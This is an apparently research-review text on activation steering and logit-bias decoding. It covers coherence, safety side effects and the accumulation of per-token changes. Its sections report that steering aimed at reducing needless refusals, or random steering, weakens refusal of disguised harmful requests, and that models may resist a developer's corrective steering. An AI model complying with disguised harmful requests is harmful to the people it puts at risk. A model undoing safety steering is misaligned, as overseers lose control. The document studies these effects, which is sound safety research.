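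Steering also does more damage at some tokens than at others. With 80% of tokens steered, perplexity was 26.5 when a controller chose the tokens based on how far the text had strayed from the target behaviour, and 39.9 when it did not.

*ChainSearch* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model's reasoning correct, applying them once before the first arithmetic step, before every step, or at further points as well. On 512 problems per setting, more frequent steering changed more answers, but here too it mainly increased the number that got worse. This doesn't demonstrate compounding either, because a fixed risk at each intervention would have the same effect.

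A case study of just a handful of sentences, examined by hand, suggests one reason why extra steering can be harmful. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) applied a past-tense vector to Llama 3.1 8B while it copied the sentence "It is snowing." When they steered only the token before the verb, the model wrote "It was snowing." When they steered the latest token throughout generation, it began "It was a day" instead. Once the verb was in the past tense, further steering seems only to have changed what the sentence was about.

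### Steering only at paragraph breaks

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steered far fewer tokens and looked directly for changes during an answer. The main model was Qwen3 1.7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. It often checks its work in paragraphs that open with words such as "Wait" or "But". Vitenko built a vector that discourages these checks and added it only at paragraph breaks, which make up about 3–5% of tokens. The main steering strength was large, with the added vector as long as the activation itself.

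The stability check used 120 mathematics questions, with steering applied at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer. Without steering, 42% of the sixth to tenth paragraphs opened with an expression of doubt, as did 47% of the 31st to 50th. With steering, the shares were 0.4% and zero, so the intended effect didn't wear off. Repetition fell during the steered answers and paragraphs stayed about the same length, so there was no sign of growing incoherence. When random vectors of equal magnitude were added at the same places, the amount of doubt stayed close to normal and repetition stayed flat.

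Vitenko also separated the effect of steering through the cache from its direct effect, by running the model with and without steering over the same 789 steered answers to hard questions, 1.93 million tokens in all. Immediately after a steered break, the probability of the next token typically changed by a factor of 793. For all other tokens, which steering could affect only through the cache, the typical factor was 1.00, and 99.1% of the factors lay between 0.8 and 1.2. About 20 tokens per answer had a larger change, and any of them could redirect the reasoning. But this is far from the gradual corruption of the cache that some researchers feared.

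Vitenko suggests that the effects may not accumulate because the steering is so sparse. The vector acted on about 36 tokens in one of these answers, compared with up to 6,000 generated tokens in a conversation in the 20-turn test. The two tests also used different vectors and different rules for picking tokens, so sparseness is a plausible but unproven explanation.

### Why steering cost more on hard problems

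The fluent, stable answers were not always correct. Accuracy fell only slightly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but by 3 to 7 percentage points on competition problems.

| Test | Model | Accuracy without steering | Change with steering | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.7B | 90.3% | −0.8 points | 46% |
| MATH-500 | 1.7B | 91.2% | −3.1 points | 31% |
| Competition problems | 1.7B | 50.0% | −7.0 points | 14% |
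| Competition problems | 8B | 72.7% | −3.2 points | 11% |
| Competition problems | 30B | 76.6% | −5.4 points | 12% |
| Competition problems | 235B | 83.4% | −5.6 points | 23% |

Within MATH-500, a set of 500 problems at five levels of difficulty, the change went from zero at the easiest level to −8.2 points at the hardest. Accumulating damage would produce this pattern, since harder problems need longer answers and so receive more steering. But the pattern would also appear if the vector removed checks that the model needed, because the model makes more mistakes on harder problems and so has more to catch.

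Most of the evidence suggests that accuracy fell because the model lost useful checks. Adding random vectors of the same length at the same places raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 0 to 0.35 points. This suggests that disturbance alone did almost no harm. Vitenko also tried forbidding words of doubt at the same places, without changing the activations. This lowered the 1.7B model's accuracy on competition problems by 6.5 points, nearly as much as steering did. Steering at half strength still lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, whereas damage from disturbance should shrink by more than half when the strength is halved.

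In a further experiment, Vitenko let the model think until it gave the same provisional answer four times in a row. Returning that answer immediately was 13.7 points less accurate than letting the model continue normally. Many of these answers were evidently wrong, and further reasoning corrected some of them.

One result fits less well. Vitenko trained a probe to predict where a useful check was about to begin, then switched steering off at those points. This preserved no more accuracy than switching it off at the same share of breaks chosen at random. The probe may have been too inaccurate, since only 1.8% of the model's episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one. If lost checks are the cause, steering makes the model less likely to recover from its own errors, so an early error is more likely to survive to the end. Errors could then persist through the text, with the cache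 contributing very little.

Stronger steering produced a more obvious breakdown. The 235B model worked at a strength of 1.5, but at 2 it reached the token limit in 39% of its answers, which Vitenko attributes to loops. At its normal strength of 1, the 1.7B model switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers to competition problems.

Reversing the vector, which encourages doubt, gave a clearer sign of feedback. On the 1.7B model, a strength of 0.25 added about 25 paragraphs of doubt per answer, 0.5 added 51, and 1 added 195. The first doubling of strength doubled the extra doubt, but the second nearly quadrupled it. At a strength of 1, 55% of answers reached the token limit, compared with less than 1% normally, and accuracy fell by 5 points. This jump would make sense if each expression of doubt made another more likely. But Vitenko did not measure how doubt changed over the course of an answer,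 so the higher strength alone may explain the jump.

### Recovery while steering continues

A steered model sometimes breaks off a bad answer and starts again while the steering is still on. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, call this endogenous steering resistance. They asked five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, and steered every generated token towards an unrelated topic. Another language model looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each attempt out of 100. They set the strength of each steering vector so that first attempts would average about 30.

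In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability while a steering vector pushed it towards body positions. It first discussed standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The new explanation was mostly relevant but contained an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, which is from optics.

Such recoveries are rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and the last attempt was better than the first in 3.8% of all answers. The rate was below 1% for the other four models, which had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Size may not explain the difference, because the largest model also differs from most of the others in architecture and training. The count also leaves out answers that return to the topic without explicitly marking the change. The researchers tried to measure those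 with a second automatic judge, but dropped it after a human scored the supposed recoveries much lower than the judge had.

Several controls narrow down the cause:

- Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 answers, so the steering does trigger the behaviour.
- Vectors made from random Wikipedia articles produced successful restarts at about the same rate, 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on one way of building vectors.
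- Suppressing 26 internal features associated with self-correction reduced the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Suppressing random features that were equally active left it at 4.2%, within the margin of error.

To isolate the effect of the text, another control had the same model continue the opening 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic steered answers in a fresh run without steering. The model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In comparable runs with steering left on, it restarted in 2–3% of cases, and about half of the restarts helped. The off-topic text is therefore enough to prompt a correction, without the model detecting altered activations.

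Multiplying the two rates gives a rough measure of how steering affects recovery. Models restart successfully in about 7–13% of unsteered continuations, but in only 1–1.5% of steered answers. A model that goes off topic can still return, whereas a repetition loop is nearly permanent. But continued steering makes an explicit return much less likely, so an occasional deviation can turn into a long bad stretch.

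McKenzie and colleagues then asked what keeps an answer on topic after a correction. Using 447 successful restarts, they scored steered continuations from three starting points. Continuations averaged 8.7 with no earlier text and 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering. The text that the model had actually written after correcting itself scored 54.5. The researchers conclude that on-topic context explains only about half of the improvement. However, the comparison favours the model's own corrections, because they selected episodes in which the later attempt had already scored higher than the first.

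Recovery also depends on steering strength. Weak steering left little to correct, while strong steering made the model repeat itself, and it seldom recovered. The model restarted successfully most often at strengths slightly below the one at which first attempts averaged 30.

An instruction in the prompt helped much more than any change in steering strength. When the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers, and successful restarts rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but each restart was no more likely to succeed. The training examples came from runs without steering, so the model had no practice correcting itself while being steered.

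The same behaviour could work against a developer who steers a model for safety, since a restart might also undo a change the developer wants. McKenzie and colleagues raise this possibility, but they steered only towards irrelevant topics, so their results don't show whether a model would resist a vector that makes it refuse a dangerous request.

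## Does steering weaken safety behaviour it was not aimed at?

Steering often weakens safety behaviour it wasn't aimed at. When researchers steered four models to stop needless refusals, the models mostly kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests, but they became easier to trick with disguised ones. Other experiments found side effects on social behaviour, moral judgement and political views. Most of the evidence suggests that refusal weakens because the steering vector overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse, although simply disturbing the model's activations seems to contribute too.

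### Why a successful intervention can have side effects

A model represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts can't all have perpendicular directions. Suppose later layers read one concept, such as the harmfulness of a request, along a direction $u$ of length one. Adding a steering vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ shifts that reading by

$$\alpha\, v\cdot u = \alpha \lVert v\rVert \cos\theta$$

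where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. A push of length 10 with a cosine of 0.2 shifts the reading by 2, even though only 4% of the push's squared length lies along $u$. Whether that changes the model's behaviour depends on how near the reading was to a tipping point.

Overlap can also come from the examples used to build the vector. To stop needless refusals, a developer might contrast helpful answers to harmless requests with refusals of the same requests. The difference should capture the model's mistake about those requests, but it will probably also capture a general tendency to comply. Adding the vector would then push the model to comply with harmless requests, as intended, but also with dangerous ones.

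### Three tests of specificity

Goyal and Daumé call an intervention specific if it changes only the property it targets, and they propose testing for three kinds of specificity. General specificity means the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means closely related behaviour survives, so a model steered to answer innocent requests should still refuse harmful ones. Robust specificity means this related behaviour also survives when conditions change, for instance when an attacker words a harmful request to get past the model's safeguards.

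Each test result is the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's, so a negative result means steering lowered the score. The study also reviewed 12 earlier papers on steering. Eight had tested general ability and two had at least partly tested related behaviour, but none had tested whether that behaviour persisted under changed conditions.

### Fewer needless refusals, weaker defences

Goyal and Daumé tried five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The first was the ordinary difference of means. The second used the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two kinds of example apart, the third trained a vector directly to make the desired answers more likely, and the fourth combined those two objectives. The fifth, partial orthogonalisation, is meant to separate needless refusal from genuine refusal before intervening.

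They used 256 training examples, including harmful requests paired with refusals so that the vectors would preserve genuine refusal. They then chose the steering strength that gave the widest gap between compliance with innocent requests and with harmful ones. The test on plainly harmful requests therefore measured nearly the same thing the tuning had optimised. For the robustness test, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 disguises and had a separate safety model score the answers.

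The table shows the results for difference-of-means steering, before and after.

| Model | Innocent requests answered | Plainly harmful requests handled safely | Disguised harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

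Safety on disguised requests fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 percentage points. Only one combination, the directly trained vector on Qwen, caused a statistically clear loss of general ability, lowering MMLU accuracy by 29 points. That vector also reduced safety on disguised requests the least, but it barely reduced needless refusals, so it is hardly a safer choice. Safety on plainly harmful requests fell by 10 points with the classifier method on Llama 3.1 8B and by 7 or 8 points with three methods on Llama 3.2 3B, and changed little in the other combinations.

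Leaving the harmful requests out of the training examples made no consistent difference. Partial orthogonalisation is designed to protect genuine refusal, but it still lowered scores on disguised requests by 9 to 25 points.

The contrast between plain and disguised requests may arise partly because plain requests start further from the point where the model stops refusing. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse follows a bell curve, equally wide for both kinds of request, and the model refuses whenever that tendency exceeds a threshold. On Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier method cut safe handling of disguised requests from 55% to 25%, which corresponds to a shift of 0.8 standard deviations. The same shift would cut the figure for plain requests from 97% to 86%, close to the measured 87%. Steering may therefore have weakened the tendency to refuse equally for both. In terms of the refusal basins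 that Finlayson and colleagues mapped, a push too weak to move a plain request out of the basin might be enough for a disguised one.

The calculation doesn't work for Gemma, though. Difference-of-means steering should have lowered Gemma's safety on plain requests from 92% to about 84%, but safety rose to 96%.

Goyal and Daumé offer a compatible explanation. They plotted activations from Qwen's layer 20 and found that disguised harmful requests lay markedly closer to harmless requests than undisguised harmful ones did. A vector that increases compliance in the region around the harmless requests would also increase it for the disguised ones. The plot shows only two dimensions out of thousands, so it can't establish how much the disguised and harmless requests overlap in the full space.

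As with refusal, accuracy looked intact in familiar conditions but fell in new ones when models were steered to trust a supplied passage that contradicts what they learned in training. The models gave the passage's answer 8 to 27 percentage points more often, and their accuracy with no passage hardly changed in most cases. But when the passage was related to the question without answering it (such as one about the 1996 basketball champions, for a question about 1994), accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points. Qwen's fell from 25% to between 1% and 8%.

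### SteeringSafety and the spread of side effects

*SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) looked for side effects across a wider range of behaviours, using a benchmark built from 17 datasets. The benchmark later grew into *SteeringSafety* (2026), which has 18 datasets and nine "safety perspectives". The areas below add up to nine if you count the two kinds of bias and the two kinds of hallucination separately.

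| Area | What the benchmark tests | Does it steer this? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Whether the model answers harmful requests | Yes |
| Bias | Stereotyped answers; agreement with toxic statements | Yes |
| Hallucination | Contradicting a supplied text; inventing facts | Yes |
| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, favouring brands, claiming human traits, prolonging conversations | No |
| Reasoning | School-level and expert-level science questions | No |
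| Epistemic integrity | Common misconceptions; subtly changing a user's stated opinion | No |
| Normative judgement | Commonsense morality; political views | No |

The researchers steer one behaviour at a time and then run all the other tests. They call the unintended changes entanglement. To measure the intended change, they calculate effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

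$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\frac{y_b^{\text{steered}}-y_b}{1-y_b}$$

Here $B$ is the set of behaviours steered and $y_b$ is the unsteered score on behaviour $b$. A rise from 60% to 70% counts as 0.25, because it closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

*SteeringSafety* tests five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Two of them, DIM and ACE, remove a direction from the activations, and ACE also shifts the activations towards a reference point. The other three, CAA, PCA and LAT, add a vector and differ mainly in how they find it. CAA takes the difference between mean activations, while PCA and LAT use the direction in which activations, or differences between them, vary most.

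All five methods had substantial side effects. The largest were on social behaviours, where scores worsened by up to 76%. Steering models toward fewer refusals also harmed their commonsense moral judgement, by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by anything from 21% to the right to 19% to the left, depending on the model. A developer trying to make a model more factual would have little reason to check its politics, and the result for one model wouldn't predict the result for another.

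These figures are the extremes from many combinations of model, method and target, so typical changes are smaller. Each social behaviour has only about 110 test prompts, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points. The benchmark also cuts free-form answers off at 64 tokens, so it doesn't measure anything a model would have written after that.

In the main experiments, two-thirds of steered Llama's answers to the political questions, and a third of Gemma's, matched neither of the two options. Siu and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities the model gave to each option instead of its answers. A large shift in the political results may not mean a change in the answers a user would read.

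Trade-offs also varied within one model family. With DIM, the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement for hallucination was 1.16 on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, −1.83 on the 3-billion version and 0.49 on the 7-billion version. The negative ratio means that steering made hallucination worse overall. For bias, the ratios were −2.67, 0.53 and 6.76, in the same order. A method's ranking on one model is therefore weak evidence of its ranking on another, even one from the same developer.

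Earlier work on refusal typically looked for side effects on reasoning and common misconceptions. Siu and colleagues found relatively small effects there, but larger changes in sycophancy and claims to human traits. They suggest that behaviours may be linked both because their meanings overlap and because the model uses the same machinery to interpret different prompts. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target behaviour often reduced side effects with little loss of effectiveness.

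Fine-tuning can also change what a steering vector acts on. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tests steering meant to reduce social bias in pretrained models, which have learned only to predict text, and in fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned ones it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. An overall score can hide this difference if it doesn't record which outputs lost probability. One hypothesis is that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, which would push unrelated behaviours closer together. If the result holds more widely, it would affect the chatbots people use, since those are fine-tuned models.

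### Overlap with refusal, or general disturbance?

As with lost coherence, steering could weaken refusal because the vector points partly against the directions that produce refusal, or because any disturbance to the model's activations may weaken it. If the vector's direction is the cause, steering the opposite way should strengthen refusal, and removing the part of the vector that opposes refusal should prevent the weakening.

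In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested the overlap explanation on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered towards traits not explicitly about refusal and measured the share of harmful requests that drew unsafe answers. For plain requests, the share usually changed by less than 15 percentage points. For disguised requests, it rose by as much as 57 points with some vectors and fell by as much as 50 with others, and the direction was often hard to predict from the trait's meaning.

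A vector's direction was a much better guide to its effect on safety. The researchers measured each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction, which is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests. In five of the six models, this similarity accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how vectors affected safety on one set of disguised requests. Unsafe answers became rarer with vectors that pointed towards refusal and more common with vectors that pointed away from it. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, similarity accounted for only 2% of the variation.

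In the Qwen models, a vector aligned with refusal sharply increased refusals of innocent requests, while one pointing the opposite way reduced them. Broken text, which would also count as safe, therefore doesn't fully explain the fall in unsafe answers. Steering can unintentionally change refusal in either direction, and a model that appears safer may simply refuse too much.

The relationship was steeper in larger Qwen models. In the 32-billion-parameter model, a 0.1 increase in cosine similarity was associated with about 19 points fewer unsafe answers per unit of steering strength, compared with about 13 in the 7-billion model. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. But cosine similarity ignores vector length, so longer vectors in the larger models could produce the same trend.

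These correlations are limited evidence about general disturbance, because Li and colleagues measured each vector's effect as the difference between steering forwards and steering backwards. Harm from general disturbance should be about the same in both directions, so it mostly cancels out. The 85% figure therefore shows that overlap predicts the part of the effect that depends on direction, but it doesn't show how large that part is.

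The researchers also removed the refusal direction from each vector before steering. In the five larger models, this reduced the change in safety by only about 15–25% on average, whereas it should have eliminated the change if that direction were the whole cause. They suggest that refusal involves several directions, of which they had removed one, and that later layers might recreate the removed component. Disturbance could also explain some of the remaining change.

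*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) provides the best evidence for separating these possibilities. Li and Kasneci used optimisation to find a direction whose removal from the steering vector would restore refusal, rather than assuming which direction causes the harm. Removing it also had to preserve the vector's intended effect without making the model refuse more innocent requests. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers.

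| Condition | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid between 13% and 45% of the increase, while removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it or more. The vector still produced most of its intended behaviour, so the recovery can't come simply from switching steering off. If steering in any direction were enough to break refusal, changing one component shouldn't have helped this much. Most of the harm from these vectors therefore seems to depend on their direction, and the standard refusal direction accounts for only part of it.

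However, the learned direction may add caution as well as remove harm. The corrected vector left both Qwen models safer than they were without steering, so it must have been pushing them towards refusal. This extra caution could be masking damage from disturbance. Li and Kasneci also tested only three behaviours, chosen because they were the easiest to steer, so the method might work less well on others.

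*The Rogue Scalpel* provides separate evidence for disturbance. It reports that steering in random directions, or with apparently benign features, can make models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Overlap with one refusal direction probably doesn't explain the random case, because nearly all random directions are close to perpendicular to it. But random steering could still strengthen refusal on some requests and weaken it on others. A model that already refuses nearly all harmful requests has almost no room to improve, so only the weakening would show up in its score.

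The results on needless refusals fit overlap better than general disturbance, because the models lost safety on disguised requests but mostly kept their fluency and their scores on knowledge and mathematics. Disturbance could still be responsible if refusal of those requests is more fragile than the abilities the benchmarks measure. Goyal and Daumé compared steered models only with unsteered ones. Steering with random vectors of the same size, on the same disguised requests, would show how much safety the models lose from disturbance alone.

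## What does shifting token probabilities do to a whole answer?

Shifting token probabilities changes a whole answer by the sum of the shifts at each step, so a shift that is hard to notice in one token can add up over hundreds. Whether the answer gets worse depends mainly on whether the shifts account for what is likely to follow each token. Learned scorers can account for this, unlike a fixed logit bias, but their small errors accumulate as the answer gets longer unless the system can delete tokens or rarely intervenes.

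### From one token to a whole answer

Suppose a developer adds a logit bias of 5 to a token with a probability of 1%. Its probability rises to about 60%. The KL divergence measures how far the new distribution $p'$ has moved from the original $p$:

$$D(p'\,\|\,p) = \sum_t p'(t)\,\ln\frac{p'(t)}{p(t)}$$

It is zero when the two are identical, and here it is about 2.1 nats. The same bias has very different effects on tokens that start with other probabilities.

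| Probability before | Probability after a bias of 5 | Divergence at that step (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.15% | 0.006 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 0.51 |
| 1% | 60.0% | 2.09 |
| 50% | 99.3% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.10 |

The bias matters most where the token was a realistic but unlikely choice, and it changes little where the token was almost impossible or almost certain.

For a whole answer, the divergences add up. With $P$ and $P'$ as the original and biased distributions over answers of $H$ tokens, the chain rule gives

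$$D(P'\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P'}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} D\big(p'(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

If the biased token starts at a probability of 1% on five steps of a 500-token answer and 0.001% on the other 495, the total divergence is 13.4 nats, of which the five steps contribute 10.5. An answer from the biased model is then typically about 660,000 times likelier under that model than under the original. Divergence includes intended changes as well as unintended ones, so the answer might differ only in containing the word the developer wanted.

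A bias of 5 adds at most about 2.4 nats of divergence at any step, so the total grows at most in proportion to the answer's length. The effect can still compound within that limit, because the formula averages over text that the biased model wrote. If using a word once makes it more plausible afterwards, later steps move from the top row of the table towards the middle.

### Why the ideal bias depends on context

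Developers usually care about whole answers. They might want only safe ones, in the same proportions as the model would have written them. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, express such a goal as a target distribution $\pi^\star(y) \propto \pi(y)\,\tau(y)$, where $\pi$ is the original model and $\tau(y)$ scores a complete answer, for example 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. They define the value of a partial answer as the average final score if the model simply carries on:

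$$V(y_{1:h}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\tau(y)\mid y_{1:h}\big]$$

For safety, this is the probability that the answer will turn out safe. A system that multiplies each token's probability by the value of the resulting partial answer, then rescales, picks tokens with probability

$$\pi^\star(y_h\mid y_{<h}) = \pi(y_h\mid y_{<h})\,\frac{V(y_{1:h})}{V(y_{1:h-1})}$$

The denominator is the value before the token, which is the average of the possible values after it. For an answer of any length, multiplying these probabilities over all the steps cancels every intermediate value and leaves $\pi(y)\,\tau(y)$ divided by a constant, which is exactly the target.

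Suppose that 90% of a model's replies to a borderline question begin with "Sure", and half of those are safe. The other 10% begin with "Sorry", and all of them are safe. Safe replies that begin with "Sure" then make up 45% of the total, and safe replies that begin with "Sorry" make up 10%. An ideal system that gave only the safe replies, in the same proportions, would begin with "Sure" 82% of the time. Ordinary sampling would match that rate with a logit bias of $\ln 0.5$, or −0.69, on "Sure". For a question about soup, where every reply is safe, the ideal bias is zero. For a dangerous request where only 1% of the "Sure" replies are safe, it is −4.6. A fixed bias applies the same value to all three prompts, so it can be ideal for at most one of them.

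Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, show that a fixed bias matches the ideal one only if the ideal correction has the same pattern across tokens in every context. Otherwise, their guarantee on the improvement in average reward loses up to

$$R\,\varepsilon\sqrt{H/8}$$

where $R$ is the range of the reward and $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance between the fixed bias and the ideal correction in any context. For a pass-or-fail reward, the guaranteed gain before this deduction is at most 0.25. In a 2,048-token answer, the guarantee therefore promises an improvement only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.016 logits across the whole vocabulary. No realistic fixed bias is that accurate. But this is a worst case, and a fixed bias can still help in practice.

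### What fixed biases have achieved

Cohen and colleagues learned a bias for every token from a model's own correct answers and applied the same biases at every step. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 30.3% to 33.1%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, a difference of only three questions out of 45. The biases favoured the layout, digits and stopping marks of correct solutions and discouraged habits such as restating the question, but they couldn't supply any reasoning.

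The researchers also trained biases that favour short answers. At settings that preserved accuracy on validation questions, Llama's average MATH answer shrank from 941 tokens to 864. Stronger settings made the model stop too early and lowered its accuracy. Cohen and colleagues point out that a bias that ignores context can suppress necessary steps and useful checks along with padding. Vitenko's vector for suppressing expressions of doubt seems to have done similar harm through a different mechanism.

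*Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) makes the bias depend on context in a limited way. At each step, the system takes the model's 100 most likely tokens, selects the half most associated with a desired style, and adds 1.5 to their logits. This multiplies the odds of picking a favoured token by about 4.5, and the divergence can't exceed about 0.27 nats per step. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, though, the other 99 candidates include some very improbable ones.

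They tested the method on rewriting news articles at three reading levels. With a bias of 1, a GPT-4o judge placed 64.7% of the texts at the intended level. This rose to 84.5% with a bias of 1.5, then fell at 2 and 2.5, which the researchers attribute to less plausible word choices. Prompting reached 37.1%, but this was a weak comparison because the models hadn't been trained to follow instructions. On the larger model, the method gave lower perplexity than prompting for reading level (8.9 against 12.0) but higher perplexity for politeness (25.9 against 18.6).

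An and colleagues also shuffled the scores among tokens, a control comparable to steering in a random direction. Accuracy on reading level fell by 28–46 percentage points, so the effect depends on which tokens receive the bias. Like Raj's controls for steering vectors, this test measured only the intended effect and not any loss of fluency.

The evidence on plain logit bias as a safety measure is thin. Cohen and colleagues leave safety evaluation to future work. An and colleagues tested toxicity, but their clearest result came from making text toxic. A judge found toxicity in 38% of outputs biased toward it and 0.5% of outputs prompted for it. The researchers acknowledge that a developer could use the method to cause harm as well as to prevent it. Neither study tested whether a bias makes a model refuse dangerous requests, or what happens to its other abilities if it does. Jain and colleagues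 came closer to testing this with their refusal tokens, but their method changed one choice per reply in a model fine-tuned for it. A model biased against particular words can still express the same thing in other words or another language.

### Scorers and reward-guided search

A more flexible approach estimates the value of each partial answer. The true value depends on every possible continuation, so developers usually train a scorer to predict it from sample answers. Several earlier methods used other signals or rules. SafeDecoding (2024) compared the model's token probabilities with those of a "safety expert" model. ARGS (2024) is a form of reward-guided search. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as taking the most likely tokens, adding a weighted safety score to each one's probability, and picking the token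 with the highest total.

Always choosing the highest-scoring token can go wrong even with a perfect scorer. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, adapted here to 20 tokens, each token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An answer that starts with 1 always earns a reward of 1/512. An answer that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten tokens are all 0, which has a probability of 1/1,024, and otherwise earns nothing. Starting with 1 therefore has the higher expected reward, so a system that always takes the highest-scoring token earns 1/512. The ideal sampler starts with 0 a third of the time, and those answers always end in ten 0s, so its average reward is more than 1/3.

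*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) warns that search methods that rely heavily on imperfect scores can select candidates whose scores overstate their quality, and that a wider search doesn't necessarily help.

### How small scoring errors add up

Rohatgi and colleagues show how errors accumulate even when a system samples tokens in proportion to their scores. Suppose a model picks the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a developer wants answers that contain no c. The ideal system bans c and tosses a fair coin between a and b. Now suppose the scorer overrates every partial answer ending in a by a fraction $\varepsilon$. The system then picks a with probability

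$$\frac{1+\varepsilon}{2+\varepsilon}$$

For an error of 10%, this is 52.4%. The largest difference in the probability that the actual and ideal distributions over whole answers give to any event is about 19 percentage points at 100 tokens, 37 at 400 and 98 at 10,000. This gap is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt H$ for an answer of $H$ tokens, so quadrupling the length roughly doubles it until it approaches its maximum. The square root appears because each token adds about $\varepsilon^2/8$ to the divergence, for a total of about $\varepsilon^2H/8$ by the chain rule, and the gap grows roughly as the square root of the divergence.

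The effect accumulates without compounding, as in Jiang and colleagues' coin-flip example. Every answer still obeys the rule against c, which is enough for a developer who cares only about the rule. A developer who wants the model's natural range of answers loses most of it when answers are very long.

Changing the distribution doesn't necessarily make longer text worse either. *COFT* (2026) tested a decoding method meant to reduce social bias, using MAUVE, a score of how closely machine-written text resembles human writing. For news summaries, the method's scores stayed within 0.01 of those for ordinary decoding at every maximum length tested.

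A scorer can also fail by reacting too late. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the original model again writes each token as 0 or 1 with equal probability, while the target is 73% ones. The scorer gives each partial answer the value it had before its latest token. This score is never wrong by more than a factor of 1.86, but it is the same for both candidates at every step, so the system writes 50% ones, just as the original model would. A safety scorer could fail in the same way if it recognised that an answer was becoming dangerous only after the next few words.

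These failures don't occur if the scorer is internally consistent, meaning that each partial answer's score equals the average of the scores after one more token, weighted by the model's probabilities. Such a scorer is the exact value function for some other target. The intermediate scores cancel as before, so the system samples exactly from that other target. The final error is then only the difference between that target and the intended one, and it doesn't grow with length. The scorer in the three-letter example is inconsistent because, with a 10% error, a partial answer ending in b scores about 5% less than the average of its continuations. Training a separate scorer to predict outcomes doesn't ensure consistency, but some scorers are consistent by design. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest this may be why the consistent ones seem to guide token choices better.

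### Correcting errors by backtracking

A late score can still show that the previous token was a mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues use this in an algorithm called VGB, which can delete tokens as well as add them. At a partial answer $y_{1:h}$, it chooses among these moves in proportion to their weights, where $\hat V$ is the imperfect score:

- add token $a$, with weight $\pi(a\mid y_{1:h})\,\hat V(y_{1:h},a)$
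- delete the last token, with weight $\hat V(y_{1:h})$

In the late-scorer example, VGB deletes zeros 65% of the time and ones 41% of the time, so ones tend to remain.

The weights also keep errors in the scores of partial answers out of the final distribution. In the long run, VGB moves between a partial answer and any one-token extension of it equally often in both directions, at a rate proportional to the extension's original probability times its score. A complete answer has only one neighbour, the same answer without its last token, so the time VGB spends at a complete answer is proportional to $\pi(y)\,\tau(y)$, as the developer wanted. Wrong scores for partial answers only make the process slower.

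This requires an exact score for each complete answer. A program can compute one for a grammar or a unit test, but safety is often a matter of judgement. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a much weaker guarantee for cases without an exact final score. For answers of 100 tokens with an average scoring error of 10%, VGB gives 90% of the target's answers at least 1/58,000 of the probability they should have. That is still far better than a shortfall that grows exponentially with length.

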